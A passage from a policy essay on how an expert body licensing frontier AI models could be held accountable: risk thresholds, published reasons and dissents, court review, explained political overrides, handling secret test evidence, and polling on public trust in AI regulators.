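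The FRONTIER Act specifies how large a harm must be to justify an order but gives no figure for its probability. The commerce secretary would therefore decide how likely the harm must be, even though that decision needs a vote more than the size of the harm does.

Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, a neighbour's risk of sudden death from an accident at a nuclear plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of their risk from other accidents. If other accidents killed 5 in every 10,000 people a year, the plant could add 5 deaths in every 10 million. The commission held two workshops and four public meetings and spent two years evaluating the goals, according to its *Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants*. But the commissioners, not Congress, chose the figure, and the goals influenced regulation without being binding rules.

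For AI, the main obstacle is that risk estimates are still very unreliable. A strict limit would also tempt developers to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set risk limits, but advise using those limits mainly to choose which abilities should trigger safeguards. Experts would then have to translate a risk of 1 in 1,000 into a test score, and could make a good deal of policy unnoticed in doing so. They should publish their reasoning as well as the score.

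### Reasons, dissents and court review

Published reasons would be most useful if they separated the risk estimate from the judgement. The body could state its estimated range for the risk, the legal limit, and how it handled uncertainty when comparing the two. Critics could then challenge the science or the limit without confusing them. Londoño argues that requiring officials to give public reasons, and allowing appeals, pushes them towards at least some objective review.

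Tucker wants decisions made by a committee of equals who deliberate and then vote. Recorded votes reveal disagreement, and members can object publicly when colleagues pursue their own goals instead of the legislature's. Researchers could not have found the party gap at the ITC without recorded votes. But a senator or a developer would also know exactly which member to pressure next time.

US courts already check whether an agency's decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious". In hard look review, judges ask whether officials considered the evidence and explained their choice, without rerunning the tests themselves. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) credits this review with keeping specialised agencies accountable, and suggests that public comments add knowledge the agency lacks. Court review and public comment both take time. As *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025)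 explains, an agency would probably have to invite comments each time it changed its licensing criteria, and criteria for AI may need to change often.

Tucker would have judges require only that a body with a clear mandate act reasonably, but apply a stricter test if the mandate is vague or the body's decisions affect basic rights. An AI licensing decision might face the stricter test if a court treated a model's answers as speech. Even with stricter review, Tucker doubts that judges can make up for a lack of democratic consent, since they enforce the goals in a statute but are also unelected.

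### Overrides that politicians must explain

Some decisions will involve war, diplomacy or a national emergency, and an elected leader may have good grounds to depart from the experts' advice. Under Tucker's principles, any power to overrule an independent body should be written into the law, and politicians should have to tell the legislature and the public when they use it. Britain's Bank of England Act 1998, for example, lets the Treasury direct monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances", but ministers must put the order before Parliament, and it generally lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it.

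An AI law could require a president who overrules the licensing body to say whether the reason is that the experts misjudged the risk or that the country should accept it. A claim that the experts were wrong would need evidence, which a court could examine. Voters would judge a decision to accept the risk. Sebelius blurred this distinction in the contraception case.

A president could avoid a public override by privately pressing the experts to change their finding. Publishing the test results before the licensing decision, as the National Research Council recommended for risk assessments, would make that harder. The override would also have to be the president's only way around the body. Otherwise, a president could use export controls to restrict a licensed model without giving the reasons an override would require.

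### When the evidence has to stay secret

Publishing a full test report could teach attackers how to defeat a model's safeguards or make a weapon, but secrecy weakens almost every tool above. Tucker calls bank supervision a "trust us" regime because supervisors insist that they cannot publish the condition of a bank, so legislators can judge their work only after the bank fails. If an AI regulator kept its tests secret, legislators might be able to judge its work only after a catastrophe.

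| Remedy | What it makes possible | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Everyone sees the verdict, the votes and the estimated risk straight away | Officials choose what to leave out |
| Reviewers with security clearance | Outside experts check the full evidence before the decision | The public must take their word, and the government can withdraw a clearance |
| Closed hearings | Members of Congress can question the body about secret results | Members may not follow the science, and cannot tell voters what they heard |
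| Delayed disclosure | Anyone can eventually check the evidence | It comes too late to change the decision |

Reviewers with security clearances offer the most protection against a bad licence, because only they can read the whole file and object in time. They would add little if the official who wants the model released chose them, so Congress or a scientific academy might make better appointments. The reviewers would also need the right to publish a dissent that leaves out the dangerous details.

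Delayed disclosure would give officials and reviewers a reason to be careful, since others would eventually see their work. The right delay depends on the information. A software flaw becomes much less dangerous once most users have installed the fix, perhaps within months, but instructions for a biological weapon may never be safe to release. To make any later changes detectable, the body could publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed report on the day of its decision. This short code is calculated from the text and would no longer match if anyone altered a word.

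None of this would justify keeping the rules themselves secret, as the White House has done with its review framework.

### Whom the public trusts

Americans tend to favour outside experts over both government and industry. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people trusted independent experts most to regulate AI, and that 66 per cent wanted more regulation. Navigator works with progressive groups, but 61 per cent of Republicans in its survey agreed. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that in July, 89 per cent of adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release and 80 per cent supported federal power to block a risky one. Only 9 per cent thought rules drafted by the industry would mainly protect the public.

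People who want the government to regulate AI do not necessarily trust it to do so well. The Next Web (2026) reported that in February, 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. An October poll found little confidence in either party to manage AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

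Trust also seems to depend on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats became more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI after Trump replaced a Democratic president. Trust in foreign governments follows a similar pattern. In Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026), 57 per cent of Peruvians who viewed China favourably trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26 per cent of those who did not. A body that people saw as part of one president's administration might therefore lose the trust of half the public at the next election, however good its tests were.

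Support for an independent regulator extends beyond the United States. Majorities in all 11 countries surveyed in 2024 wanted an independent authority for generative AI, from about 60 per cent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 per cent in Britain, according to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026). But respondents most wanted strict rules on workplace AI when it eliminated jobs without raising firms' profits, and wanted them much less when it also created jobs. An expert body limited to catastrophic risks would leave concerns about employment to politicians, as Tucker's principles require, which might disappoint some of its supporters.

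People who say they trust experts may also reject an expert decision they dislike. An experiment could test this by telling all participants about the same licence refusal, attributing it to scientists for some and to the president for others, and varying whether the refused model would have helped them. If losing out reduced support for the scientists as much as for the president, the high trust reported in these surveys would do little to protect an expert body in a real dispute.
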